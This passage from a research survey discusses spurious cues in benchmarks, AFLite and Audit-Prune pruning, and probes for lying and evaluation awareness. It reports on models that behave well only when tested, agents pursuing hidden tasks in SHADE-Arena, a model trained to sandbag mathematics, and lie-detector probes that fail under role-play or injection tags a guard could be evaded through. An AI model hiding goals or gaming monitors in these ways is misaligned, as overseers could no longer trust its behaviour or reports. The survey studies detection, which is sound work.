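Negation doesn't fit the model of "pizza", because changing it often does change the correct answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, therefore use two measures:

- The probability of necessity. Among examples that have both the feature and the label, how often would the label change if something else replaced the feature?
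- The probability of sufficiency. Among examples that have neither, how often would adding the feature produce the label?

A film director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency for sentiment, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency for contradiction, so even an ideal solver has to use it along with the rest of the sentence.

Features that should affect the label need different tests from features that shouldn't. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which use paired edits to check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make a small change that reverses the correct label and check that the prediction changes with it. Swapping the director's name is an invariance test. Deleting "not" is usually a sensitivity test, so a changed prediction may be correct.

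Testing whether a model treats such a feature as sufficient requires keeping the feature and changing its context, which can make the examples harder in other ways. Joshi and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa-large on pairs where the hypothesis shares most of its words with the premise but doesn't follow from it. It got 93.6% right on pairs from MultiNLI and 56.2% on pairs from HANS. The HANS pairs also require understanding passives and other constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so the lower score reflects more than reliance on shared words.

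These distinctions help with negation in TruthfulQA. Removing "no" from a true answer can make it false, so the word affects whether the answer is true. But negation makes true statements false as well as false statements true, so the meaning of "no" doesn't explain why it appears in four times as many true answers as false ones. That imbalance comes from the choice of questions. When the topic is a misconception, the false answer tends to assert something and the true one to deny it. If the benchmark had as many questions about surprising truths, negation would affect each answer's truth just as much but would predict the label much less well. A solver should therefore use the word's meaning but not its frequency, which is a shortcut.

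The tags also combine an irrelevant feature, their spelling, with a relevant one, the source of a request. Renaming the tags doesn't change whether an action is safe, but a payment may be fine if the user asked for it and not if a web page did. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call the correlation "not obviously spurious" because the source matters. However, AgentDojo's attack templates add the tags, and a real attacker could leave them out, so a guard that relied on them would be easy to evade. Tags that the agent's own software put around all outside text would be much better evidence.

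The causal rule gives no clear answer for the refrigerator because the result depends on which change the researcher imagines. Changing "refrigerator" to "lamp" in the question changes the correct height, so the word seems to be legitimate evidence. But the average height of refrigerators seems irrelevant, since this refrigerator would stay the same height even if every other one changed.

### Knowledge that a good solver would use

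Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to the goal of making every word uninformative. They first argue that it doesn't go far enough. Take a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set passes the single-feature test. But a model can still memorise the four pairs of words, and it may call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the makers would have to balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. If they balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, each text would be equally likely to have either label, so a model could not learn to predict the labels from the texts.

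Schwartz and Stanovsky's second argument is that many of these correlations are knowledge. They cite estimates that only 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit, so readers have to fill in the rest with what is usually true. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. A question about who the US president is usually refers to the current one, though the answer would be different in a conversation about 2019 or the television drama *The West Wing*. A model that never learned such defaults would be worse at understanding language. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not fall back on.

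This is a stronger argument about training data than about tests. A model has to learn somewhere that refrigerators are about 165 cm tall, but a test of visual measurement doesn't have to reward it for knowing that. Gardner and colleagues could also reply that a default is useful only if the solver notices when it doesn't apply. Schwartz and Stanovsky partly agree, since they want models to ask for more information or decline to answer when the context is unclear. They gave a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier a sentence whose writer was very surprised that a film differed from what they had expected. The surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant, but the classifier labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence.

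### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified 287 papers by what they objected to in such correlations, and some papers had more than one objection:

| Objection to the correlation | Share of papers |
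|---|---|
| It doesn't hold in new data | 44% |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 36% |
| Using it causes harm | 28% |
| A person wouldn't use it | 18% |
| It isn't causal | 4% |

Several objections to a cue often apply at once. The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays has nothing to do with the lungs, it could mislead a model at a new hospital, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient.

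In other cases the criteria conflict. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the tides will keep predicting the brightness even though they don't cause it. Online comments that mention certain minorities are more often abusive, but a filter that uses this fact will delete harmless comments about those groups. A system that is supposed to outperform doctors may need cues that doctors don't use.

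Bell and Wang also point out that papers rarely specify which new data a correlation should hold in. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so making the most common objection without describing where people will use the model leaves it incomplete.

A predictive cue can invalidate a test of vision even when none of the four common objections applies to it. For example, the usual height of a refrigerator holds in most kitchens, is relevant to a question about height, is a cue people use, and harms nobody. But a model could use it to estimate a refrigerator's height without using the image.

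### Judging a cue by the purpose of the benchmark

Brown and colleagues call a pattern a shortcut if and only if it makes the visual input redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding. Where the pattern comes from doesn't matter. A model that relies on an object's usual height is using a true fact about the world, but its answer is not evidence that it can measure anything in a picture.

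A cue can be sensible to use and still make a benchmark a poor test of the intended skill. Suppose the refrigerators in a benchmark average 165 cm tall, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a model's visual estimates have a typical error of 20 cm. Always answering 165 gives a typical error of 10 cm. The most accurate strategy gives 80% weight to the average and 20% to the visual estimate, which lowers the error to 8.9 cm. A good solver should therefore rely mostly on the average, but because using the picture improves its answers by only about 1 cm, the benchmark can hardly distinguish a model that uses the picture from one that ignores it. If the standard deviation were 50 cm, using the picture would reduce the error from 50 cm to about 19 cm. The picture's redundancy is therefore a matter of degree, although the "if and only if" definition suggests a yes-or-no property.

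The same reasoning applies outside vision. In AgentDojo-Traj, a guard that blocks every tagged step catches all the unsafe steps but also blocks 37% of the safe ones. The guard still has to judge the tagged steps to tell safe from unsafe, but it can allow the other 547 steps, 45% of the dataset, without judging them because every untagged step is safe.

If the purpose of the benchmark changes, the verdict on a cue can change too:

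| Cue | A shortcut in a test of | Fair evidence in a test of |
|---|---|---|
| Negation in an answer | Knowing which statements are true | Recognising that two statements contradict each other |
| A tag around outside text | Judging whether an action is safe | Noticing which text is untrusted |
| The usual height of a refrigerator | Measuring objects in a picture | Everyday knowledge |

A single benchmark can also serve two purposes. Brown and colleagues found that a larger language model raised MMMU scores more than access to the pictures did. This is a flaw if someone cites MMMU as evidence of visual understanding, but it matters much less if they want to know whether a model has mastered university subjects.

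Changing a benchmark's purpose doesn't make every cue fair. Brown and colleagues imagine a benchmark of questions about which of two objects is closer to a desk, where the answer is "lamp" unusually often. In a test of vision, this is a shortcut whatever the reason for it. In a test of everyday knowledge, it is fair evidence if lamps really do tend to stand near desks, because a model that answers "lamp" has then learned something about rooms. But if the program that generated the questions happened to pick scenes with lamps near desks, the model has learned only a quirk of how the program chose them.

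## Do probes for lying and evaluation awareness detect what they claim?

Researchers train probes to detect what a language model's answers may not reveal, such as whether it is lying or has noticed that it is being tested. Most probes are logistic regressions on the model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on one layer at the end of a text takes 3,584 numbers as input. These can reflect the text's topic, layout, tone and length, as well as anything the model represents about truth or tests. Training fits whatever combination of these numbers matches the labels, and the researcher then names the probe after the labels.

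Suppose one number records a prompt's format (+2 for a benchmark question, −2 for a casual message) and another records its purpose (+1 for a test, −1 for real use). If every benchmark question in the training data is a test and every casual message is real, the two numbers predict the label equally well. A logistic regression probe whose weights start at zero learns weights in the ratio 2 to 1, so format contributes four times as much to the score as purpose does. A real request in benchmark format then gets a score proportional to 4 − 1 = 3, and the probe classifies it as a test.

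### Tests that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. The usual way to train a probe for it is to contrast benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design:

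| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (school mathematics) | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Casual format** | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | Users' first messages to a chatbot, from ShareGPT |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting, for example by turning a request into a question with four options. Devbunova chose casual messages that matched the benchmark questions in length, and removed any answers DeepSeek-V3 had added.

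The standard probe trained only on the usual contrast, benchmark questions against casual messages. A second probe trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. Both read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is how often they called a prompt an evaluation:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
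| Test dialogues in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output matched the format of the requests whenever format and purpose disagreed. Rewriting the requests in formal, academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect on the output, so the cue was layout rather than tone.

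The second probe learned something other than format, but it may not have learned to detect a prompt's purpose. All the real requests, including the rewritten ones, came from ShareGPT, and all the tests came from other datasets. Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same sources, so it might have learned to recognise ShareGPT's typical topics. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, and a single line of dialogue is a rough stand-in for a casual test. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, even though people wrote them to test models. Holding out whole sources from training would be a harder test of whether the second probe detects purpose.

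### Does the model make the same mistake?

Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, but evaluation awareness is about whether the model thinks the prompt is a test. A model might reasonably think so when a request is rewritten as a four-option question, because that format looks like a test. The standard probe would then be detecting evaluation awareness correctly even though its output disagreed with the label.

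*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this possibility. The study used Devbunova's prompts to test how well open models could themselves tell tests from real use. The best AUC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on a different set of chat transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts. It recognised over 90% of the tests in benchmark format but almost none of the real requests in that format. The model and the standard probe therefore made the same mistake, although this doesn't prove that the probe was detecting the model's judgement.

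Nayan and colleagues also report that probes on the models' activations still separated the two kinds of prompt, with an AUC above 0.98, under rewrites that pushed the models' own judgements below chance. However, the probes could have used any difference between the prompts that remained after the rewriting.

Larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the stated reasons for models with under 5 billion parameters, but about 60% near 12 billion. Most of the other reasons at that size involved recognising a known benchmark or working out why someone would ask the question. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the trend is a reason not to generalise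 from Devbunova's one 8-billion-parameter model to much larger ones.

A researcher can also keep the format constant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and differ only in the wording that suggests a test or real use. This removes layout as a cue, but the probe could still respond to a word like "benchmark" even if the model infers nothing from it.

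### Lie detectors and role-play

Many lie detectors are trained on examples in which the model was told to lie, so the label also records which instructions the model received. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such probes detect falsehood or something that usually accompanies it.

The researchers asked three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, nearly 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would deny the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 responses. They counted a character's false answer as a lie because it contradicted what the model said by default.

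Most of eight probes from earlier work separated the true and false answers well. But each true answer followed the assistant's system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) and each false answer followed a character's, so a probe could use the prompt alone. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both answers placed after the character's prompt. They also built three sets of conflict examples:

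- Likelihood. The prompt contains solved examples in which a scoring rule rewards false answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- Persona belief. The model plays a character, such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. Nothing tells the model to say so.
- Compliance. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", ignores the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

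These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The third row is a version of the second that von Klinski and colleagues adapted to chat.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
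| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Orders to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
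| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

An AUC near zero means the probe consistently rated the false answers as more truthful. Every earlier probe did worse than chance on at least one set of conflict examples, and for all but one probe that was the compliance set. A likely reason is that developers train models to be honest, so in ordinary data the true answer is usually the one that follows instructions.

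Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. In a third of the examples, the system prompt instructed the model to give the wrong answer. The researchers supplied both answers and labelled each as true or false. With that instruction, the model assigned over 99% of the probability to the wrong answer, so neither likelihood nor compliance predicted the label across all the training data. The probe in the third row was trained without such examples, and its AUC on compliance was 0.105.

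The new probe's three perfect scores are not strong evidence, because the researchers designed its training data to remove those cues. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play answers with the same prompt is stronger evidence, since it had not trained on such characters, but truth conflicts with likelihood and compliance in that test too. The "Did you lie?" probe's results on Gemma 4 suggest that more cues remain to be found. It was nearly perfect on all three sets of conflict examples, yet scored 0.171 on the role-play answers with the same prompt.

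### False statements that deceive nobody

A lie detector might also react to falsehoods that nobody would call deceptive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human-like failures of AI, such as deception, needs stronger evidence. As a demonstration, they tested two of the earlier probes on harmless text from Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on characters with a reason to lie.

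The probes classified 87% to 100% of responses as deceptive in tests where the model said false things without trying to deceive. In one test, it sarcastically called the Mona Lisa "completely-underappreciated". In another, it played "wrong answers only" and described the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. In a third, it was an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

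The probes did better when the model paraphrased or translated someone else's lie or spoke as an alien, raising false alarms less than 36% of the time. The alien test may have been easier because some of the alien's answers were true, as in the published example, where it names Russia as the largest country. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on characters raised false alarms 96% of the time and the other probe only 4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two probes don't detect an intention to deceive, but caution that other probes may behave differently.

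Their definition of a lie conflicts with the one von Klinski and colleagues use. A false answer given in character counts as a lie in one set of tests and as honest in the other, so no probe could do well on both. The new probe learned to flag wrong answers the model was told to give, so it would presumably also flag answers to a "wrong answers only" prompt. That would help someone who wants to keep false claims from readers, but someone looking for a model that deceives its developers would have to sort through false alarms about jokes.

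*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the training instructions affect a probe's performance. The probes were trained on the beginnings of factual statements, each placed after an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The statements were the same under both instructions, so the probes learned to detect which instruction the model had received. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

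With the usual wording, the probe had an AUC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In one case, a prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie, which fits the compliance results. A probe built using orders about lying under pressure did better on this part of MASK, with an AUC of 0.697.

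They recommend choosing a probe for the kind of deception that matters most. The 0.697 figure is slightly optimistic because they used the test data to pick the best of several probes. But the choice was fairly stable, since they picked the same probe in nine of ten trials that used only half the data.

### Word counts in public safety datasets

Some training data can be separated by vocabulary alone. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, examined 26 public datasets on topics such as toxic comments, jailbreaks and deception. They could run a grouped five-fold audit on 14 of them, using a classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. The classifier's AUC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14.

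Some of these words may be fair evidence of harm, but a probe could score well on such a dataset by detecting vocabulary rather than any representation of harm or honesty in the model.

Wu and Wei built six datasets of minimal pairs to make this harder, each with at least a million training examples:

| Dataset | What the label records | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether a statement is false | The answer, such as "United States Army" or "United States Marine Corps" |
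| Sycophancy | Whether the assistant agrees with a false claim | The user's claim |
| Policy violation | Whether the content breaks a rule | The rule |
| General harm | Whether a request is harmful | A few words, such as "twenty pound" or "stage money" in a request about printing banknotes |
| Jailbreak | Whether the request inside a jailbreak is harmful | The request |
| Prompt injection | Whether an instruction hidden in data is harmful | The instruction |

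In the truth dataset, each false answer is the true answer for someone or something else, so a probe can't just learn that certain answers are false. The statements cover 37 relations, from birthplaces to political parties, and no relation appears in both the training and test sets.

The harm dataset needed more correction because Claude wrote its 522,671 pairs, and Claude's writing habits became cues to the label. A program listed words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless request, and Claude then tried to use them in the other one. Even so, 13,896 more pairs had "never" only in the harmful request than only in the harmless one. A round of edits reduced the difference to 7,377. For "own", which appeared more on the harmless side, the difference fell from 14,815 to 5,988.

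Some cues remain in the truth dataset too. One test item asks whether Genichi Kawakami's given name is Gen'ichi or Angelo, and the spelling reveals the answer. A classifier given one statement at a time has an AUC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on the subclass relation.

Probes still worked on the truth dataset, but they needed more data or larger models. With a million labels, the AUC rose from 0.82 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.944 for the largest (72 billion). With only 32 labels, the probes were close to chance, whereas the same number was enough for an AUC of at least 0.90 on seven of the 14 public datasets.

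Minimal pairs don't guarantee that a probe detects what its name suggests. In the sycophancy dataset, the assistant agrees with the user in both halves of a pair, so a probe could get every label right by detecting false claims and ignoring the agreement. Both halves of a jailbreak pair contain the same jailbreak and differ only in whether the request inside it is harmful. A probe trained on those pairs doesn't learn to recognise jailbreaks, although it does learn to recognise harmful requests despite the jailbreak, which is useful.

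### The case for varied training data

Better data can produce much better lie detectors. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, including conversations, deception games and agents' work. Half contain a statement that the model should know is false. They also controlled for transcript length and the number of messages.

Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, and all four combinations occur. A probe therefore can't reliably classify the reply using only whether it is "yes" or "no", or only whether the first answer was a lie.

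Researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an ordinary task and, in some runs, also follows instructions to pursue a hidden one. The best probe recognised steps towards the hidden task with an AUC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions scored 0.977 and used much more compute. The probes were still improving when the researchers had used all their training data.

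The hidden instructions are a possible cue here, as the characters' system prompts were in the role-play tests. But the agent also had these instructions before it began the hidden task, and Hollinsworth and colleagues counted those earlier steps as honest. A probe that detected only the instructions would have flagged those steps too.

Another experiment removed the clues in the text by comparing two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. The transcripts had the same structure, so a word-count classifier would have no basis for separating the lies from the honest denials. A probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. A wider test of eight models with hidden goals measured how well the probe separated each model's denials of its own goal from its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUC was above 0.90 for five models, but only 0.63 for one trained to deliberately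 do badly at mathematics. The researchers argue that this model may not believe it has the goal unless the conversation contains an example of the behaviour.

A simpler method is to ask the model whether it responded truthfully and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On these eight models, this did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. The information was therefore available without a probe, although the probes had a clear advantage on SHADE-Arena.

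A probe that detects lies can be a useful monitor even if the model doesn't use the information that the probe reads, but a claim about how the model produces its answers needs other evidence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to compare what a truth probe reads in Gemma 2 9B with what affects the model's answers. Only two of the 16 features that best matched the probe were also among the 16 that most influenced the model's choice between "true" and "false", although the overlap expected by chance was just 0.02 features.

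## Can a benchmark be built or repaired to be free of shortcuts?

A benchmark's makers can delete items that give away the answer, rewrite them, or design the benchmark so that fewer such cues arise. None of these approaches can guarantee a benchmark without shortcuts, because nobody can test for every possible cue. But all three have weakened known shortcuts, some of them considerably.

### Deleting whatever is easy to predict

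AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", deletes the examples whose labels a simple classifier finds easiest to predict. It needs no list of suspected cues. The method first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a large test of common sense, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tried it on several other datasets. It works as follows:

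1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset, then set that part aside. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 examples for this and discarded them afterwards.
2. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. Split these examples at random, train a linear classifier on one part, and record its predictions for the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
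4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its recorded predictions that were right.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
6. Repeat from step 3 until too few examples reach the threshold, or until the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

If the classifiers predict an example's label correctly in 18 of 20 attempts, the example's score is 0.9, which makes it a candidate for deletion at a threshold of 0.75.

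Ideally, the procedure would compare every possible subset of the dataset and keep the one on which such classifiers do worst. There are far too many subsets for that, so AFLite deletes examples in batches and recalculates the scores each time. This repetition makes the remaining examples harder. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what was left, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

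These are their main results on SNLI:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 |

The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen examples. The hypothesis-only score fell by 23.5 points to 48.5%, so the filter removed much of the known shortcut, but the score is still well above the 33% expected from guessing.

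People also did about ten points worse on the filtered examples. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete examples that are genuinely easy. The classifiers in a shortcut audit aren't given the intended signal, but AFLite's classifiers are, because their inputs are computed from both the premise and the hypothesis. An example can therefore be predictable because it contains a shortcut or because the inference is obvious, and AFLite deletes both kinds.

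Better evidence that it removes shortcuts comes from using the filtered examples for training. A less strict version of the filter kept 182,000 SNLI examples. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on these and tested it on the conflict examples in HANS, where the hypothesis reuses material from the premise but doesn't follow from it:

| Training examples | Hypothesis uses the same words | Hypothesis is an unbroken stretch | Hypothesis is a grammatical unit |
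|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| 182,000 at random | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| 182,000 kept by AFLite | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The model did better on all three kinds of conflict example when trained on a third of the data, though the results in the last column varied a lot between training runs. The filter was less useful for images. On a set of unusually hard photographs, an image classifier got 10.4% right after training on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet.

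### The choice of filter model

Filtering a benchmark with one model may make it unfair to that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each in turn as AFLite's filter on the evaluation sets of four benchmarks, including SNLI and MultiNLI, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

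Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters generally produced harder tests. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The scores were then so close that a few answers could change the models' ranking, and the ranking also depended heavily on the choice of filter.

No model rose in the ranking on a set it had filtered, and all but the weakest fell several places. Something similar seems to happen when people write questions to make a particular model fail. Adversarial NLI used RoBERTa-large as the target model in its second and third rounds. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored about at chance on those rounds, while RoBERTa-large scored clearly below chance.

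Filtering also made the ranking depend more on examples with disputed labels. Five crowd workers had labelled each evaluation example in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stronger the filter, the more they had disagreed about the examples it kept. Such examples may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Accuracy is a poor measure for them because it counts only the majority's label as correct. Combining several filter models might spread the disadvantage more fairly, but it would not solve this second problem, which appeared with every strong filter.

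Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to building tests against current models. Such a test is certain to give those models low scores, but they argue that this only obscures the abilities the test should measure. They would prefer work on benchmark design, label reliability, the number of examples and the handling of social bias. But Phang and colleagues think such tests can be useful if researchers evaluate many different models and don't judge a test's difficulty by the model used to filter it.

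### Deleting pairs that reinforce a known cue

Audit-Prune, the method that Namjoo and colleagues used to clean TruthfulQA, targets only cues that the auditor has chosen in advance. It doesn't delete a pair of answers just because a language model can tell which one is true. Each pair *i* gets a score for how strongly it supports the shortcut:

*b*ᵢ = Σⱼ |*β*ⱼ| × |*d*ᵢⱼ|, counting only features where *d*ᵢⱼ has the same sign as the average difference

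Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the difference in feature *j* between the true and the false answer, measured in standard deviations, and *β*ⱼ is that feature's weight in the audit's logistic regression.

Suppose true answers in a benchmark tend to contain more negations and more words, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for word count. In one pair, the true answer is two standard deviations higher in negations and one lower in word count. The pair's score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because the word count goes against the trend and so adds nothing. In another pair, the true answer is half a standard deviation higher in negations and one higher in word count, so the score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Audit-Prune would delete the first pair before the second.

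The full procedure has four steps:

1. Delete the pair with the highest score.
2. Refit the logistic regression to the remaining pairs, recalculate all the scores, and repeat the audit with grouped cross-validation.
3. Continue until the AUC is no higher than a chosen target. Namjoo and colleagues recommend 0.53 for TruthfulQA.
4. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that would not push the AUC above the target. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

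Refitting makes a large difference. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and deleted them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.58. With refitting, they reduced it to 0.51 and still kept 401 pairs. The last step often restores 50 pairs or more.

With the target of 0.53, 476 of the 790 pairs remained. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and the accuracy of the six-feature classifier fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. A faint cue remains, since the confidence interval for the AUC (0.503 to 0.557) excludes 0.5. The remaining pairs still cover all 37 of the benchmark's topic categories.

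Namjoo and colleagues tested 14 open models on both versions to check whether the smaller benchmark ranks them in the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.915. Deleting the same number of pairs at random gave an average of 0.961, and 8% of the random subsets had a lower correlation than the pruned benchmark. Pruning therefore changed the order a little more than random deletion usually does, but the difference could be due to chance. If some models had benefited from the cues more than others, pruning should change the ranking.

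Namjoo and colleagues also adapted AFLite to TruthfulQA. After it had filtered the dataset to 476 pairs, the six features still gave an AUC of 0.603. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because its deletions were selected to lower this AUC, whereas AFLite targets any kind of predictability.

For the same reason, the AUC of 0.528 is weak evidence that the benchmark is clean in other respects. The conflict examples are a better test because they played no part in the pruning. Five of the nine probes tested, including the one on Llama-3.2-3B, did significantly better on them after training on the 476 pairs instead of all 790. The other four showed no clear change. But the six-feature classifier still got every conflict example wrong after training on the cleaned data. The weak cue left after pruning apparently still points in the same direction, and a classifier with no other signal to use will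 rely on it.

### Pruning questions about videos

Brown and colleagues repaired VSI-Bench, the test of spatial reasoning in videos of rooms, with a similar method called Iterative Bias Pruning. It uses the bias scores from their audit, which measure how well a classifier can answer each question without the video. The designer deletes a small batch of the highest-scoring questions, reruns the audit on the rest, and repeats until the scores are low enough or a fixed number of questions has been deleted.

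Designers repeat the audit after each round of deletions because removing questions changes the patterns in those that remain. If half of all counting questions have the answer "2", deleting some of them makes "2" a worse guess, so the other questions with that answer become less predictable. The deletions could also make "3" the best guess. A designer who made every deletion using the first set of scores might remove too many questions of one kind and leave a new shortcut behind.

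They then tested LLaVA-Video-7B on both versions of the benchmark, before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 questions from the same templates:

| | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, before fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 |
| Original benchmark, after fine-tuning | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| Pruned benchmark, before fine-tuning | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 |
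| Pruned benchmark, after fine-tuning | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.6 |

Pruning lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 12.7 points without the video and 8.4 points with it, so the pruned benchmark depends more on the video. The repair is only partial, though. On the original benchmark, fine-tuning raised the score by 18.8 points without the video and 20.4 points with it, so the gain without video was 92% as large. On the pruned benchmark, the gains were 11.7 and 17.4 points, or 67%. A developer who reported the 17.4-point gain as an improvement in spatial reasoning would still be exaggerating.

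### What deletion leaves behind

Pruning removes only the cues that its classifier can detect. BERT failed on HellaSwag's filtered endings, for example, but a newer model did not. TruthfulQA's 476 pairs could likewise contain cues that the six features don't measure, such as telltale words or patterns that involve the question. Adding many more features might catch these, but Namjoo and colleagues warn that Audit-Prune could then overfit, deleting pairs to remove patterns that arose only by chance.

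Deleting questions also makes a benchmark less precise. For a model that scores around 50%, the standard error is 1.8 points with 790 questions and 2.3 points with 476. This matters little when models' scores are far apart, but it makes rankings less reliable when scores are close.

A smaller benchmark doesn't necessarily have weaker shortcuts. An earlier project selected 100 TruthfulQA questions to stand in for the full set and save computing time. Namjoo and colleagues audited 95 of them and found an AUC of 0.702, almost the same as for the whole benchmark.

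Deleting questions can also change what a benchmark measures. Removing TruthfulQA's pairs with negated true answers weakens the shortcut but also discards some good questions about misconceptions. Just over 56% of the questions that TruthfulQA classed as adversarial remained, compared with 65% of the others.

### Adding the opposite case

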